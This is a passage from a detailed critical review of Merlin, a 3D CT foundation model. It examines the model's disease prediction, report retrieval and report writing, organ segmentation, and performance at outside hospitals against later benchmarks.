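With a tenth of the labels, Merlin averaged 0.71, about the same as the photograph network reached with all of them. This is the best argument for Merlin on this task, because a hospital studying an uncommon disease may have only a few cases. But a tenth of the labels included just 9 to 20 positive examples of each disease, so a different random tenth could have produced quite different results. For example, the network pretrained on codes scored 0.75 for ischemic heart disease with nine positive examples, slightly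 more than with all 69, but only 0.47 for hypertension, which is worse than guessing.

The full results are uncertain as well. If the test set was a third the size of the training set, it had about 23 patients who were later diagnosed with osteoporosis. The usual formula would then give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.91 for Merlin's 0.80. *Merlin* reports 0.76 to 0.84, which would be too narrow even for a test on 68 patients who later got the diagnosis and 527 healthy patients. The published intervals therefore probably understate the uncertainty, and the models' ranking could change for several of the diseases.

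These predictions have a lower AUROC than those for present diagnoses but aren't less useful, because the diseases are more common. About 16% of the training examples were progressors. If 160 of 1,000 patients will develop a disease, and the scores again follow two bell curves, a model with an AUROC of 0.757 could catch 110 of them with about 260 false alarms. Roughly 30% of the alarms would be right, compared with 8% in the earlier example. The real share would be lower if the way patients were sorted made progressors look more common than they are.

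The NIH release compares 75% with 68%, but the fair comparison is 76% with 71%. The release's figures probably come from reading a relative gain as percentage points. The paper and the 2024 preprint of *Merlin* both put the lead over the photograph network at "7%". The rounded averages show that this is a relative gain, because 0.76 divided by 0.71 is 1.07.

### Can a scan reveal risks that doctors miss?

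No radiologist took part in the five-year test, so it provides little evidence that Merlin detects features people miss or can't see. In the NIH release, Blankemeier says the results hint at features in scans that human eyes may miss. The later summary makes the stronger suggestion that Merlin can detect features that trained radiologists can't. Radiologists can see calcified arteries and thin bones, but may leave them out of the report because they are unrelated to why the patient came in.

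The comparison also lacks a simple baseline such as age. The patients in the Stanford dataset were 54 years old on average, with a standard deviation of almost 20 years, and all six diseases become more common with age. A model that only estimated a patient's age from the scan would probably score well above 0.5. The team did not compare Merlin with earlier tools for the same purpose either. One such tool, published by Blankemeier and others in 2022, predicted several chronic diseases from abdominal CT, and the team took its six diseases from that work.

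*Glyph* offers better evidence. Holland and colleagues kept Merlin frozen and used a sparse autoencoder to break its embeddings into 343 features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each embedding as a combination of a few features out of many, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognizable, such as an enlarged spleen. They did the same for models of radiology reports and laboratory tests, then checked which features were associated with any of 141 later diagnoses.

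Holland and colleagues found 4,463 statistically significant links, about half of them from the images. Only 26.8% remained significant after they adjusted each link for age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, alcohol use and up to ten related features. For example, fluid in the abdomen, which is mostly a sign that a patient is already very ill, was linked to 68 later diagnoses before the adjustment and 14 after it. Some features represented tubes and drains, and the researchers warn that these features could distort predictions that use the whole embedding, as Merlin's five-year predictions do.

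Nearly half of the image features associated with later disease were not consistently described in the radiologists' reports. One group of features, for calcified and narrowed arteries, remained associated with later dementia after adjustment for known heart risks, while the matching features from the reports did not. So Merlin's embeddings contain information about risk that the written reports lack, though a radiologist might be able to see it if asked to look for it.

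Holland and colleagues also used a stricter test than the Merlin team had. For 21 later diagnoses, they built a prediction model from markers already described in published studies, such as low albumin in the blood. Its average AUROC was 0.749. Adding the ten best features for each diagnosis, drawn from scans, reports and laboratory tests combined, raised the average to 0.774. The gain was larger for sepsis, from 0.673 to 0.706. Dementia prediction did not improve, despite the link with the arteries, because the known markers already gave an AUROC of 0.871.

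## Can it match scans to reports and write reports?

Merlin can usually pick a scan's own report out of a pool of 64, a task on which the 2D baselines do little better than guessing. It is much worse at writing reports. Its reports follow the layout of a Stanford report and describe normal organs fairly well, but they omit most abnormalities. *Decompose and Describe* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that Merlin's reports mention, on average across 30 findings, only about one in six of the cases present.

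### Picking one report out of 64

The matching task is called cross-modal retrieval. The team divided the Stanford test scans and their reports into separate pools of 64 pairs. For each scan, Merlin calculates the cosine similarity between the scan's embedding and that of every findings section in the pool, then ranks the sections. It succeeds only if the scan's own section ranks first, so guessing would succeed 1 in 64 times (1.6%).

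The team also ran the task in reverse, from text to scan, and repeated both versions with impression sections.

| Task, in pools of 64 | OpenCLIP | BiomedCLIP | Merlin | Merlin, right answer in the top eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan to findings section | 1.6% | 2.1% | 69.6% | 96.8% |
| Findings section to scan | 1.7% | 2.1% | 68.7% | 96.5% |
| Scan to impression section | 1.6% | 1.7% | 25.3% | 66.3% |
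| Impression section to scan | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.7% | 70.6% |

Merlin trained only on findings sections. The team also tested it on impressions to check that it had not learned a shortcut that works only on long findings texts. Its score of 25.3% is still far above chance, so it can use a kind of text it never saw in training. Unfamiliar wording probably explains only part of the drop. Impressions are also short, and one that says only that nothing explains the patient's pain would fit many scans in a pool.

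Merlin picks the correct findings section 78.0% of the time in pools of 32 and 60.8% in pools of 128, so its accuracy drops nearly nine points with each doubling. In pools of 1,024, where guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, *Merlin* reports a success rate above 30%.

These scores don't show that Merlin detects the details that matter to a doctor, because it could match many reports from conspicuous features while missing a small tumor. Six unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true of half the patients, are enough to single out one scan in 64 (2⁶ = 64). The patient's sex is one such fact, and a missing gallbladder or a recent operation narrows the pool further.

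### A weak contest

When matching findings sections with scans, Merlin ranks the correct match first more than 30 times as often as BiomedCLIP. But OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP were never trained on whole CT scans paired with reports, and they can't process the full text of many findings sections. Both score so close to chance that almost any model that had learned something from the Stanford reports would have beaten them. The result shows that general 2D models can't do this task well, but not how Merlin would compare with a stronger competing model.

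The versions that the team extended to 3D and trained on Stanford reports are a fairer comparison. Merlin clearly beat these too, and the best of them, BiomedCLIP, did only slightly better than guessing. However, the team trained them in very small batches, which is a particular handicap in matching. BiomedCLIP had the largest batches, with only 16 scans each.

The weak baselines also make it hard to interpret Merlin's result on 7,000 scans from another medical center. The team says Merlin remained five to seven times better than the baselines, but if the baselines were again at about 2%, Merlin's own rate was only around 10 to 15%. The team notes that reports differ greatly in structure and language between institutions.

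Hospital records already link scans to their reports, so hospitals rarely need Merlin to match them. The team proposes using it to find similar earlier cases for a radiologist to compare. The test doesn't measure that directly, because a nearly identical patient's report counts as a wrong answer. A researcher could also search an archive for scans that fit a typed description. For both uses, the top-eight figures are more relevant than the first-place rate, because a person can look through several results.

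### From scan features to sentences

To write a report, the language model RadLlama-7B uses the image encoder's grid of 490 positions, each with 2,048 numbers. RadLlama-7B represents each piece of text as 4,096 numbers, so the team trained a single linear layer to convert each position's 2,048 numbers into 4,096. The language model then processes the 490 converted positions in the same way as pieces of text.

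The model then receives an instruction to write the report section for one organ system, such as the spleen. It writes that section, and the process repeats for the next system. During training, the team kept RadLlama's original weights fixed and adjusted only added weights, equal to about 5% of the model. This method, low-rank adaptation, needs much less memory than retraining the whole model.

The design has some weaknesses. *NV-Reason-CT* points out that the language model receives the 490 positions as a flat list, without coordinates for where each one lies in the body. NV-Reason-CT's own design includes depth, height and width coordinates for every position. Merlin's instruction also has only the scan and the name of a section, so the model can't check a new section against what it has already written.

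### Four ways to score a report

The team compared each generated report with the radiologist's, using four scores that run from 0 to 1:

- **BLEU** measures how many of the generated report's word sequences, usually one to four words long, also occur in the radiologist's report.
- **ROUGE-2** measures the overlap in two-word sequences.
- **BERTScore** compares embeddings of the words, so that different words with similar meanings can match.
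- **RadGraph-F1** extracts the findings from both texts, along with details such as location and severity, and calculates an F1 score from the matches.

BLEU and ROUGE-2 can score a wrong report higher than a correct one because they count shared word sequences. If the radiologist wrote "there is a small left pleural effusion", a generated report that says "right" instead of "left" still shares four of the six word pairs. "A little fluid surrounds the left lung" is correct but shares none.

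### Merlin's lead over RadFM

Merlin beat RadFM on all four scores. For the full report, its RadGraph-F1 was 0.293, against 0.008 for RadFM. Its ROUGE-2 was 0.262 against 0.011, and its BERTScore was 0.588 against 0.224.

The averages hide large differences between organs. These are the RadGraph-F1 scores for some of the 13 sections:

| Section | RadFM | Merlin |
|---|---|---|
| Adrenal glands | 0.106 | 0.879 |
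| Spleen | 0.283 | 0.805 |
| Pancreas | 0.091 | 0.748 |
| Liver and biliary tree | 0.080 | 0.380 |
| Lower thorax | 0.020 | 0.319 |
| Musculoskeletal | 0.008 | 0.293 |
| Gastrointestinal tract | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Full report | 0.008 | 0.293 |

The adrenal glands are usually normal, and Stanford's radiologists usually report this in the same few words. If they write only "normal" in 85 of 100 reports, a program that always writes "normal" will match those 85 without using the scans. The team did not test such a program, so it's unclear how much of the 0.879 reflects the image. The bowel is long and has many possible abnormalities, so stock phrases help less there, and Merlin's lead over RadFM shrinks to 0.075.

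The 13 sections average 0.50, well above the score for the full report. A one-word section counts as much as a long one in that average, while in the full report the longer and harder sections carry more weight. (Both models' full-report scores are identical to their musculoskeletal scores, so one pair may be a copying error.)

BLEU is a poor measure for the short sections. Merlin's ROUGE-2 for the adrenal glands is 0.882, but its BLEU is 0.030, probably because a text such as "adrenal glands: normal" is too short to contain a four-word sequence.

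RadFM was a very weak baseline, partly because it had not trained on Stanford's reports and so didn't match their style. Merlin has the same problem at other hospitals. *A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026) found that its report writing failed on another hospital's non-contrast scans until the researchers retrained it. But RadFM also seems unable to recognize abdominal findings. Liu and colleagues tested it on the Merlin test scans with yes-or-no questions, which don't depend on writing style, and its AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. RadFM has 13 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as RadLlama-7B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

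### Mistakes in the sample reports

The team published three of Merlin's reports alongside the radiologists' versions and marked the errors phrase by phrase. In one, Merlin correctly reported that the lining of the uterus was thickened, but it missed gallstones that were visible on the scan and noted in the radiologist's report.

The second patient had recently had a Whipple procedure, a major operation that removes part of the pancreas. Merlin correctly identified the operation and the missing gallbladder. It reported fluid around only the right lung, but there was fluid around both. It also reported a hysterectomy, but the radiologist described a fibroid growing from the uterus.

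The radiologist's report on this patient has an error too. It lists the pancreas as "normal", apparently because the radiologist forgot to change a default entry in the template, but correctly describes the surgery further down. Merlin's pancreas section was more accurate on this point, but the difference would lower Merlin's score in any comparison of the two sections.

Merlin's third report contradicts itself. It describes the gallbladder as normal, but elsewhere attributes a slightly wide bile duct partly to the gallbladder's removal. One section describes a cyst in the left kidney, and another reports no kidney lesions. The "pelvis" section describes the liver, gallbladder and spleen, then breaks off mid-sentence. Such contradictions are to be expected from a model that writes each section without access to the others.

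The same report gives "series 3 image 207" as the location of the kidney cyst. Merlin receives a resampled scan of 160 slices with no series numbers, so this reference can't have come from its input. Merlin presumably learned from radiologists' reports to include such references and made one up. Radiologists also describe findings as "stable" or "new" by comparing them with earlier scans, which Merlin isn't given. Some of its training text therefore can't be derived from the scan, and even a model that described each scan perfectly would lose points for leaving that text out.

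### How many findings do the reports miss?

The team admits that Merlin "tends to under-report positive findings" and calls its work an early demonstration. It says that when Merlin does report a finding, that finding or a related one is usually present in the scan. The team did not count missed or wrongly reported findings across the test set.

Wang and colleagues used a text classifier to check Merlin's reports for 30 abdominal findings and compared the results with reference labels. Average recall was 16.7%, which confirms that Merlin under-reports. Average precision was only 34.5%, so about two-thirds of the findings Merlin named did not match the labels. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the findings it names are usually present. Missing labels could make some correct statements look false, and Wang and colleagues did not count related findings as matches, but the reports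 probably contain more false alarms than the Merlin team's examples suggest.

The team suggests that Merlin could write a first draft of the report for radiologists. A draft with these error rates might save them some typing about normal organs, but they would still have to search the whole scan for findings it left out.

### Scores that reward wrong facts

In *CT-FineBench*, Yuan, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how well the usual scores detect factual errors. They had a language model rewrite radiologists' reports from the Merlin test set in two ways. One version changed the wording but kept every fact, and the other kept nearly all the wording but changed details such as the location or size of a finding. A score that detects factual errors well should rate the first version much higher.

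They also proposed their own score, based on questions about the details of each finding in the radiologist's report, such as its location and size. They prepared 20,120 questions for 5,082 reports. A language model checks the generated report for the answers and gives each one 1, 0.5 or 0 points. For example, a size within 10% of the true one gets 1 point, and a missing answer gets 0.

All scores in the table are out of 100. BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L are closely related to the scores the Merlin team used. GREEN uses a language model to find and explain clinical errors.

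| Score | RadFM's reports | Merlin's reports | New wording, right facts | Same wording, wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 29.8 | 60.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 9.7 | 27.4 | 42.3 | 70.1 |
| BERTScore | 80.0 | 85.0 | 88.2 | 93.3 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 2.2 | 18.7 | 53.3 | 63.4 |
| GREEN | 1.3 | 30.2 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| CT-FineBench | 1.0 | 22.4 | 86.9 | 45.6 |

BLEU-2, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and RadGraph-F1 give higher scores to the reports with wrong details. GREEN gets the order right but scores Merlin's reports above accurate rewrites of the radiologist's own. *RadAgent* (2026) reports that GREEN scores are biased by length and can fall sharply when the reference report lists many normal organs, as Stanford's reports do. In *M3*, Hosseini, Ibrahim and Serag (2025) calculated GREEN separately for each region of the body because its developers had trained it on shorter reports.

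CT-FineBench is the only one of the six that works as intended, but the test suited it because the researchers changed the same kinds of details that its questions cover. It also has a major weakness. All its questions concern findings in the radiologist's report, so it doesn't penalize a model for inventing others. Merlin's reports scored 22.4, less than a quarter of the available points.

None of the scores correlates closely with expert opinion. Two experts rated the factual accuracy of 100 of Merlin's reports on a ten-point scale. The correlation with their ratings was 0.37 for RadGraph-F1, 0.33 for CT-FineBench and 0.17 for BLEU-2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the researchers compared only the ranking of the reports, CT-FineBench did best, but its correlation was only 0.40. Merlin's lead over RadFM is large enough to be meaningful despite these weak correlations, but a difference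 of a few points between two good models might not be.

### Newer models on the same test set

Scores based on findings are easier to interpret because they show whether a report includes the right abnormalities. Wang et al. and Liu et al. both calculated average F1 scores for 30 findings on the Merlin test set.

| Report writer | Findings F1 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| RadFM | 0.8% | Liu and colleagues |
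| Hulu-Med | 3.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Hulu-Med | 4.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 9.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| Merlin | 16.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| RadSight-8B | 19.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| NV-Reason-CT | 26.2% | Liu and colleagues |
| Merlin, retrained | 30.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| ORGANIC-3D | 37.7% | Liu and colleagues |
| DeCAD | 39.4% | Wang and colleagues |

The two groups extracted findings from the reports in different ways, but they got similar results for Hulu-Med, a general medical model, so a rough comparison seems fair. Merlin is ahead of the general medical models but well behind the newest CT models. DeCAD and ORGANIC-3D had the advantage of training on Merlin's public dataset, as Merlin did.

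Much of the recent progress comes from changing how models write reports. Wang and colleagues found that models recognize more findings than they report. When they asked RadSight-8B about each finding separately, it detected 68.1% of the cases, but its free-form reports on the same scans mentioned only 16.2%. Precision was similar in both tests, so the model wasn't just answering "yes" more often.

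This is probably because most sentences in a radiology report describe something normal, so a language model trained to predict the next word can do well by predicting more normal findings. Wang and colleagues therefore trained models to list the abnormal findings first and then write the report, one region of the body at a time. Merlin's F1 rose from 16.8% to 25.5% with further training on scans and reports alone, to 27.2% when it listed the findings first, and to 30.7% when it also worked by region. Merlin's features can evidently support a much better report writer than the original, which the Merlin team had left for future work to tune further.

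Liu and colleagues arrived at the same idea. Training ORGANIC-3D to list its findings before writing raised its F1 from 10.9% to 37.7%. Reports they assembled directly from the model's yes-or-no answers, with no free writing, scored higher still, at 48.2%.

Comparisons based on text similarity are less consistent. Merlin's RadGraph-F1 ranges from 0.187 in Yuan and colleagues' test to 0.293 in the original paper. Liu and colleagues measured 0.318 for ORGANIC-3D and 0.191 for NV-Reason-CT, but they warn that models can raise such scores by copying the style of the reference reports. On chest scans, for example, the model CT-CHAT tied for the highest GREEN score although its findings F1 was only 17.3%.

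Even the best of these systems is unreliable. DeCAD's reports include 42.3% of the findings present, and only 43.1% of the findings they include match the labels. Drafts may still save time. In a preliminary study by NV-Reason-CT's developers, expert radiologists' average reported reading and reporting time fell by half with the model's help.

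## Can it outline organs as well as a tool built for that?

Merlin outlines healthy organs nearly as well as nnU-Net, a system built for outlining. When both trained on 293 scans, nnU-Net's average Dice score was about 0.006 higher. With only a tenth of those scans, Merlin scored 4.7% higher. But when nnU-Net's developers tested Merlin on a much wider set of outlining tasks in 2026, it fell behind, most clearly on tumors.

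### Labelling every point of a scan

Outlining, or segmentation, means giving every point of a scan a label, such as "liver", "left kidney" or "none of these". In Merlin's test, that meant choosing one of 21 labels for each of about 8 million points. Doctors can use the outlines to measure an organ's volume, and radiotherapy planners use them to keep the beam away from healthy tissue. Outlining one CT scan by hand takes 30 minutes to several hours, according to *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images* (Qamar, 2026).

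nnU-Net builds on U-Net, a network with two halves. An encoder shrinks the image while working out what it contains, and a decoder enlarges the result back to full size. Shrinking blurs the edges, so "skip connections" carry detailed features from the encoder directly to the decoder.

nnU-Net adapts this design to each dataset. From the size and spacing of the training scans, it chooses the resolution, the depth of the network, the shape of its filters and the size of the block it processes at a time.

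*nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) shows that adapting a network's design to the dataset can help more than pretraining. The comparison used a pancreas dataset in which the spacing between slices differs greatly from the spacing within them. A network with a fixed design scored 0.565 without pretraining and 0.618 with it. Adapting the design raised those scores to 0.637 and 0.670.

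### How Merlin learned to outline

Merlin's encoder reduces a scan to a coarse grid, which has enough detail to recognize a large spleen but far too little to trace one. The team therefore added a U-Net decoder. Each of its blocks doubles the resolution, adds the matching features from the encoder through a skip connection, and applies two more layers of filters. The encoder started with the weights from its earlier training, but the decoder learned only from the outlined scans.

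The team split the 401 TotalSegmentator scans, which covered the chest, abdomen or pelvis, into 293 for training, 74 for validation and 34 for the final test. The 20 structures include seven vertebrae, from the lowest one in the chest (T12) to the top of the sacrum (S1), and the sacrum itself as a separate structure. Each structure has equal weight in the average, so the seven vertebrae make up 35% of the score and the liver 5%.

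The team ran every model inside nnU-Net's own software, with the same data preparation and 1,000 rounds of training. This was fair, and it gave Merlin a well-tested training procedure. The comparison also included the transformer Swin UNETR and two copies of Merlin's network without its CT training, one starting from random weights and the other from weights learned on photographs.

### With 29 training scans

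The team used a random tenth of the training set, about 29 scans, to simulate a hospital with few outlined scans. Merlin's average Dice score was 4.7% higher than nnU-Net's. It scored higher on 12 of the 20 structures, including five by about 5% and the prostate by 41%.

One gain that large can lift the whole average. If both figures are relative gains, as most percentages in *Merlin* are, the prostate's share of the lead is:

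share = (0.41 × p / 20) / (0.047 × A) = 0.44 × p / A

Merlin's 41% gain on the prostate is possible only if nnU-Net's Dice score there was 0.71 or less, because Dice can't exceed 1. If that score was 0.5 and nnU-Net's average over all 20 structures was 0.8, the prostate supplied 27% of Merlin's lead, and the other 19 structures still improved by about 3.5% on average. With a prostate score of 0.7 and the same average, the prostate's share would be 38%. If the percentages are Dice points rather than relative gains, its share is 44%. So the prostate probably accounts for between a quarter and a little under half of Merlin's lead.

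The prostate result is also one of the least certain. Women don't have a prostate and some of the scans show only the chest, so probably fewer than half of the 29 training scans and of the 34 test scans included one. A different selection of training scans could have given nnU-Net several more examples to learn from.

Harsy and colleagues repeated their small-sample tests with three random draws, which shows how much the scores depend on the draw. With 20 training scans, Merlin's score for abdominal organs varied only from 0.81 to 0.83, while its score for vertebrae ranged from 0.38 to 0.57. Neighboring vertebrae look much alike, and a model that traces one perfectly but gives it the wrong number gets no credit. The Merlin team describes only one draw, and more than a third of the structures in its test are vertebrae.

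It's also unclear how much of the lead came from pretraining. Merlin and nnU-Net also differ in network design, and Merlin processed the whole prepared scan at once, which may help it tell one vertebra from the next. Two copies of Merlin's network without CT training are a better control. Merlin beat both with few scans and with many, but the team reports differences of only around 0.01 among the three. If that figure also holds for the 29-scan test, most of the lead over nnU-Net came from something other than Stanford's scans and reports.

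### With all 293 scans

nnU-Net came out ahead when it had the full training set, by about 0.006. That is too small a gap to matter to a doctor, and it may be chance. In Harsy and colleagues' test on 60 scans of abdominal organs, the 95% confidence interval for Merlin's average Dice score extended about 0.011 either way. A direct comparison on the same scans is more precise than that, but the Merlin team had only 34.

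The team offers two explanations. Merlin's 152-layer encoder may fit the training scans too closely, because it is much deeper than nnU-Net's network and is based on a design for classifying images. Also, nnU-Net's settings, including how much of the surrounding scan each prediction can use, are tuned for outlining.

Overfitting is usually worst when there is little data, so depth doesn't easily explain why Merlin's deep network did better than nnU-Net with 29 scans but worse with 293. Pretraining could explain this by giving Merlin a head start that matters less as nnU-Net is trained on more scans.

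Another likely reason is that training on reports teaches a network what is in a scan but very little about where each organ's edges are. Relatedly, the Merlin team suggests that training a network to fill in hidden parts of a scan preserves geometric information, which may be useless or even harmful for classification.

Harsy and colleagues' results fit that idea. They pretrained a convolutional network, the same broad type as Merlin's encoder, by hiding three-quarters of each scan block. This improved its outlining but lowered its average AUROC on eight classification datasets from 0.729 to 0.681. Training that helps a network outline organs may therefore make it worse at recognizing disease.

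### The exception to "across all tasks"

The team's statement that Merlin outperforms single-task baselines "across all tasks" is wrong for outlining with the full training set. It's also wrong for the small set of 29 scans if each structure counts as a task, as it does in the total of 752, because Merlin did best on only 12 of the 20 structures.

NIH's wording, "exceeded or matched", is easier to defend, since a gap of 0.006 is nearly a tie. NIH's later summary that Merlin struggled with outlining is too harsh if it refers to this test. The team is more careful elsewhere in the paper, where it reports nnU-Net's lead and lists outlining among the tasks that need more work.

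### Do pretrained models beat nnU-Net now?

Most pretrained models still don't beat nnU-Net at outlining organs when there are plenty of labels. Harsy and colleagues compared nnU-Net with Merlin and six other pretrained models on 34 datasets, using half of each for training. None of the seven had a higher average Dice score than nnU-Net. The only pretrained model that did was their own convolutional nnFoundation model, trained on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans.

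The table gives some of the CT results and the average for all 34 datasets. The "larger nnU-Net" is an updated version with a bigger network and no pretraining.

| Target | Merlin | Default nnU-Net | Larger nnU-Net | nnFoundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs (WORD) | 0.852 | 0.831 | 0.857 | 0.855 |
| Spleen | 0.973 | 0.967 | 0.973 | 0.974 |
| Liver and its tumors | 0.805 | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.828 |
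| Pancreas and its tumors | 0.563 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.670 |
| Colon cancer | 0.196 | 0.378 | 0.369 | 0.440 |
| Average of 34 datasets | 0.680 | 0.696 | 0.704 | 0.715 |

On healthy abdominal organs, Merlin beat the default nnU-Net by 0.021 but did not beat the larger version. nnFoundation and the larger nnU-Net share a network design and scored almost the same, so pretraining made no visible difference here. On colon cancer, Merlin scored about half as high as either nnU-Net. The Merlin team's own test included no tumors, so it covered the part of the task that Merlin does best.

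Even nnFoundation leads the default nnU-Net by only about 0.02. About 0.008 of that comes from the bigger network and the remaining 0.012 from pretraining.

Harsy and colleagues are not neutral, because their group developed both nnU-Net and nnFoundation. Their setup may also have hurt Merlin's performance, because they gave it blocks of a different shape from the scans it had trained on and scaled the density values differently. Among the eight pretrained models, Merlin's average rank was worse on CT (4.9) than on MRI (4.0). Its low overall average is therefore not explained by the MRI scans, which made up about half of the datasets and which Merlin had not trained on.

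### When labels are scarce

The case for pretraining is stronger when there are few outlined scans, but Merlin's own advantage did not hold up in Harsy and colleagues' tests. These are average Dice scores over the three random draws:

| Target | Training scans | Merlin | Larger nnU-Net design, no pretraining | nnFoundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs (AMOS, CT and MRI) | 20 | 0.823 | 0.833 | 0.843 |
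| Abdominal organs (AMOS, CT and MRI) | 100 | 0.878 | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| Vertebrae | 20 | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.667 |
| Vertebrae | 100 | 0.579 | 0.723 | 0.796 |
| Kidneys and their tumors | 20 | 0.640 | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| Kidneys and their tumors | 100 | 0.808 | 0.838 | 0.848 |

Merlin trailed a network with no pretraining in every row, although the gap on abdominal organs was small. That network was larger than the default one the Merlin team used, and training was shorter, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. But Merlin's win with 29 scans now looks specific to one dataset and one baseline.

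nnFoundation led in every row, and its advantage over the unpretrained network was usually larger with 20 scans than with 100. Other work also finds that pretraining helps when labels are scarce. *Semi-Supervised 3D Medical Segmentation from 2D Natural Images Pretrained Model* (2025) reports that a 3D U-Net struggled to outline the pancreas when it had only a handful of labelled scans, and that pretraining a 2D network on ordinary photographs helped a great deal.

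*GALA-3D* (2026) reports a larger benefit from pretraining. On kidney and colon tumor datasets, its pretrained model did better with a tenth of the labels than an unpretrained transformer did with all of them. Networks without pretraining failed mainly on lesions, which they missed or confused with nearby tissue.

However, a transformer without pretraining is much easier to beat than nnU-Net. Harsy and colleagues' transformer averaged only 0.585 on the 34 datasets when it started from random weights.

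### Tools that need no training

A hospital has little reason to train a model for the 20 structures in Merlin's test, because the TotalSegmentator project also offers a finished tool, built on nnU-Net. Qamar says it outlines 104 structures on CT and was trained on more than 1,000 scans. Kenia and colleagues used it in their work on Merlin.

A shortage of labels matters more for structures that no existing tool covers, such as an unusual tumor or anatomy altered by surgery. Merlin's outlining is untested or weak in these same cases.

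Newer tools let a user outline a structure by typing its name instead of training a network for it. According to Qamar, one such model, SAT, was trained on more than 70 CT, MRI and PET datasets and matches networks trained for a single task. Qamar also warns that these tools can be slow on 3D scans, that their results depend on the wording of the request, and that they sometimes outline structures that aren't there.

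Pretraining is also becoming part of the specialist tool. Harsy and colleagues have released nnFoundation inside nnU-Net. nnFoundation adapts the pretrained network to each new dataset before training begins. This adaptation added an average of 1.2 Dice points across the 34 datasets, about as much as the pretraining did.

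## Does its performance hold in other hospitals and other parts of the body?

Merlin still recognizes abdominal findings at other hospitals, but less well than at Stanford. Its average F1 was 0.647 at the first outside site, compared with 0.741 at Stanford. On chest scans, its features are useful to a hospital with thousands of labelled scans to train a classifier, but Merlin does much worse when it works from written descriptions alone. Merlin failed at writing reports for Egyptian scans taken without contrast dye until researchers retrained it.

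### Three outside sites

The team tested the model on the 30 abdominal findings using scans from one site in another state and two in California. *Merlin* doesn't name the sites. Co-authors ran the model on the scans from the out-of-state site and one of the California sites, so those tests were not independent, although the data were new.

| | Stanford test set | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
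| Location | California | Another state | California | California |
| Abdominal scans | 5,137 | 6,997 | 25,986 | 4,872 |
| Average age | 54.5 | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Slices thicker than 3 mm | 0.1% | 98.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Main scanner makers | GE 61%, Siemens 39% | GE 99.6% | Canon 96% | GE 92% |
| Scans at 100 kilovolts | 38% | 9% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Scans at 120 kilovolts | 57% | 60% | 95% | 92% |
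| Merlin's lead over the best rival (F1) | 17.2% | 34.4% | 15.7% | 8.9% |

Site 1 differs from Stanford mainly in its thick slices. Each slice shows the average density over its thickness, so small features stand out less. For example, a lesion 3 mm thick and 40 Hounsfield units darker than the liver around it looks at most 24 units darker in a 5 mm slice. Only 18 of the roughly 20,000 scans used to train and validate Merlin had slices thicker than 3 mm.

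The scans from site 2 test Merlin on unfamiliar equipment, because nearly all of them came from Canon machines and Merlin's training data had no Canon scans. Each manufacturer has its own way of turning X-ray measurements into images, which affects the images' sharpness and noise.

Site 3 differs from Stanford in scanner maker and tube voltage, which sets the energy of the X-rays. Contrast dye looks brighter at 100 kilovolts than at 120. Stanford used both settings, while site 3 almost always used 120. The change is mild because most of Merlin's training scans were also taken at 120 kilovolts and most came from GE machines.

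### How far did the scores fall?

The F1 of 0.647 (95% confidence interval 0.607 to 0.678) comes from the first outside set the team tested, which appears to be site 1. If that set had equal numbers of positive and negative scans, as at Stanford, always answering "present" would score slightly higher, at 0.667. If Merlin also made false positives and false negatives equally often, it was right about 65% of the time, compared with 74% at Stanford.

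The 2D models extended to 3D lost about a quarter of their F1 at site 1. Merlin beat the best of them, BiomedCLIP, by 34.4%, which implies an F1 of about 0.48 for BiomedCLIP. The team reports that all the other models scored below chance there. Merlin's own score also dropped at site 1, so its lead was largest there because the other models' scores fell more.

A model that scores below chance may still have some ability to recognize disease. If thick slices make every scan match the "absent" phrases slightly more closely, the model will miss most cases even if it still ranks sick patients above healthy ones. A hospital could correct this by using its own scans to choose a new cutoff. AUROC would measure how well the model ranks patients, but the team reports only F1 for the outside sites.

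The team credits Merlin's lead at site 1 to its 3D image encoder, arguing that the rivals had the same training data and text encoder. But the paper's methods section describes the text encoder only for ResnetCLIP, and the extended models were trained for far fewer passes through the data than Merlin. The 3D encoder may well have helped, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

The team also reports an average lead of 19.7% across the three sites, a simple mean raised by the larger lead at site 1. At both California sites, Merlin's lead was smaller than the 17.2% it had on the Stanford test set. These leads are relative figures, so they don't show how far Merlin's own score fell. The 0.689 that Patsatzi and colleagues measured at Tri-Valley for a Stanford-trained model suggests a smaller drop there than at site 1.

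### Labels from automatic searches

The labels may explain part of the drop. At sites 1 and 2, the team searched the reports for the same "present" and "absent" phrases it had used at Stanford. At site 3, it used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to extract the labels from the findings sections. The team checked the Stanford labels by hand but describes no such check for the outside sites.

According to the team, the scores at site 1 probably fell partly because radiologists there, unlike Stanford's, don't share a template for negative findings. But Merlin gets only the scan and the prompts in this test, so the reports' wording can affect its score only through the labels, by making some of them wrong or by changing which scans enter the test.

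The confidence interval for the outside score is about two and a half times as wide as the one for the Stanford score, even though site 1 had more scans. This suggests that the search found usable labels for far fewer of site 1's scans.

The different labelling method also makes site 3 hard to compare with the other two. A phrase search finds only cases that the radiologist described in expected words, which may be the more obvious ones. A language model can also find cases described in unusual words. The smaller lead at site 3 could therefore be due to a harder test as well as a different hospital.

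### The chest, with a trained classifier

For the chest, the team used 63,711 scans from site 3, labeled by the same family of language models. It trained classifiers on 57,468 of them and tested the classifiers on the other 6,243. The 24 conditions included lung nodules, emphysema, pulmonary embolism and tears in the wall of the aorta.

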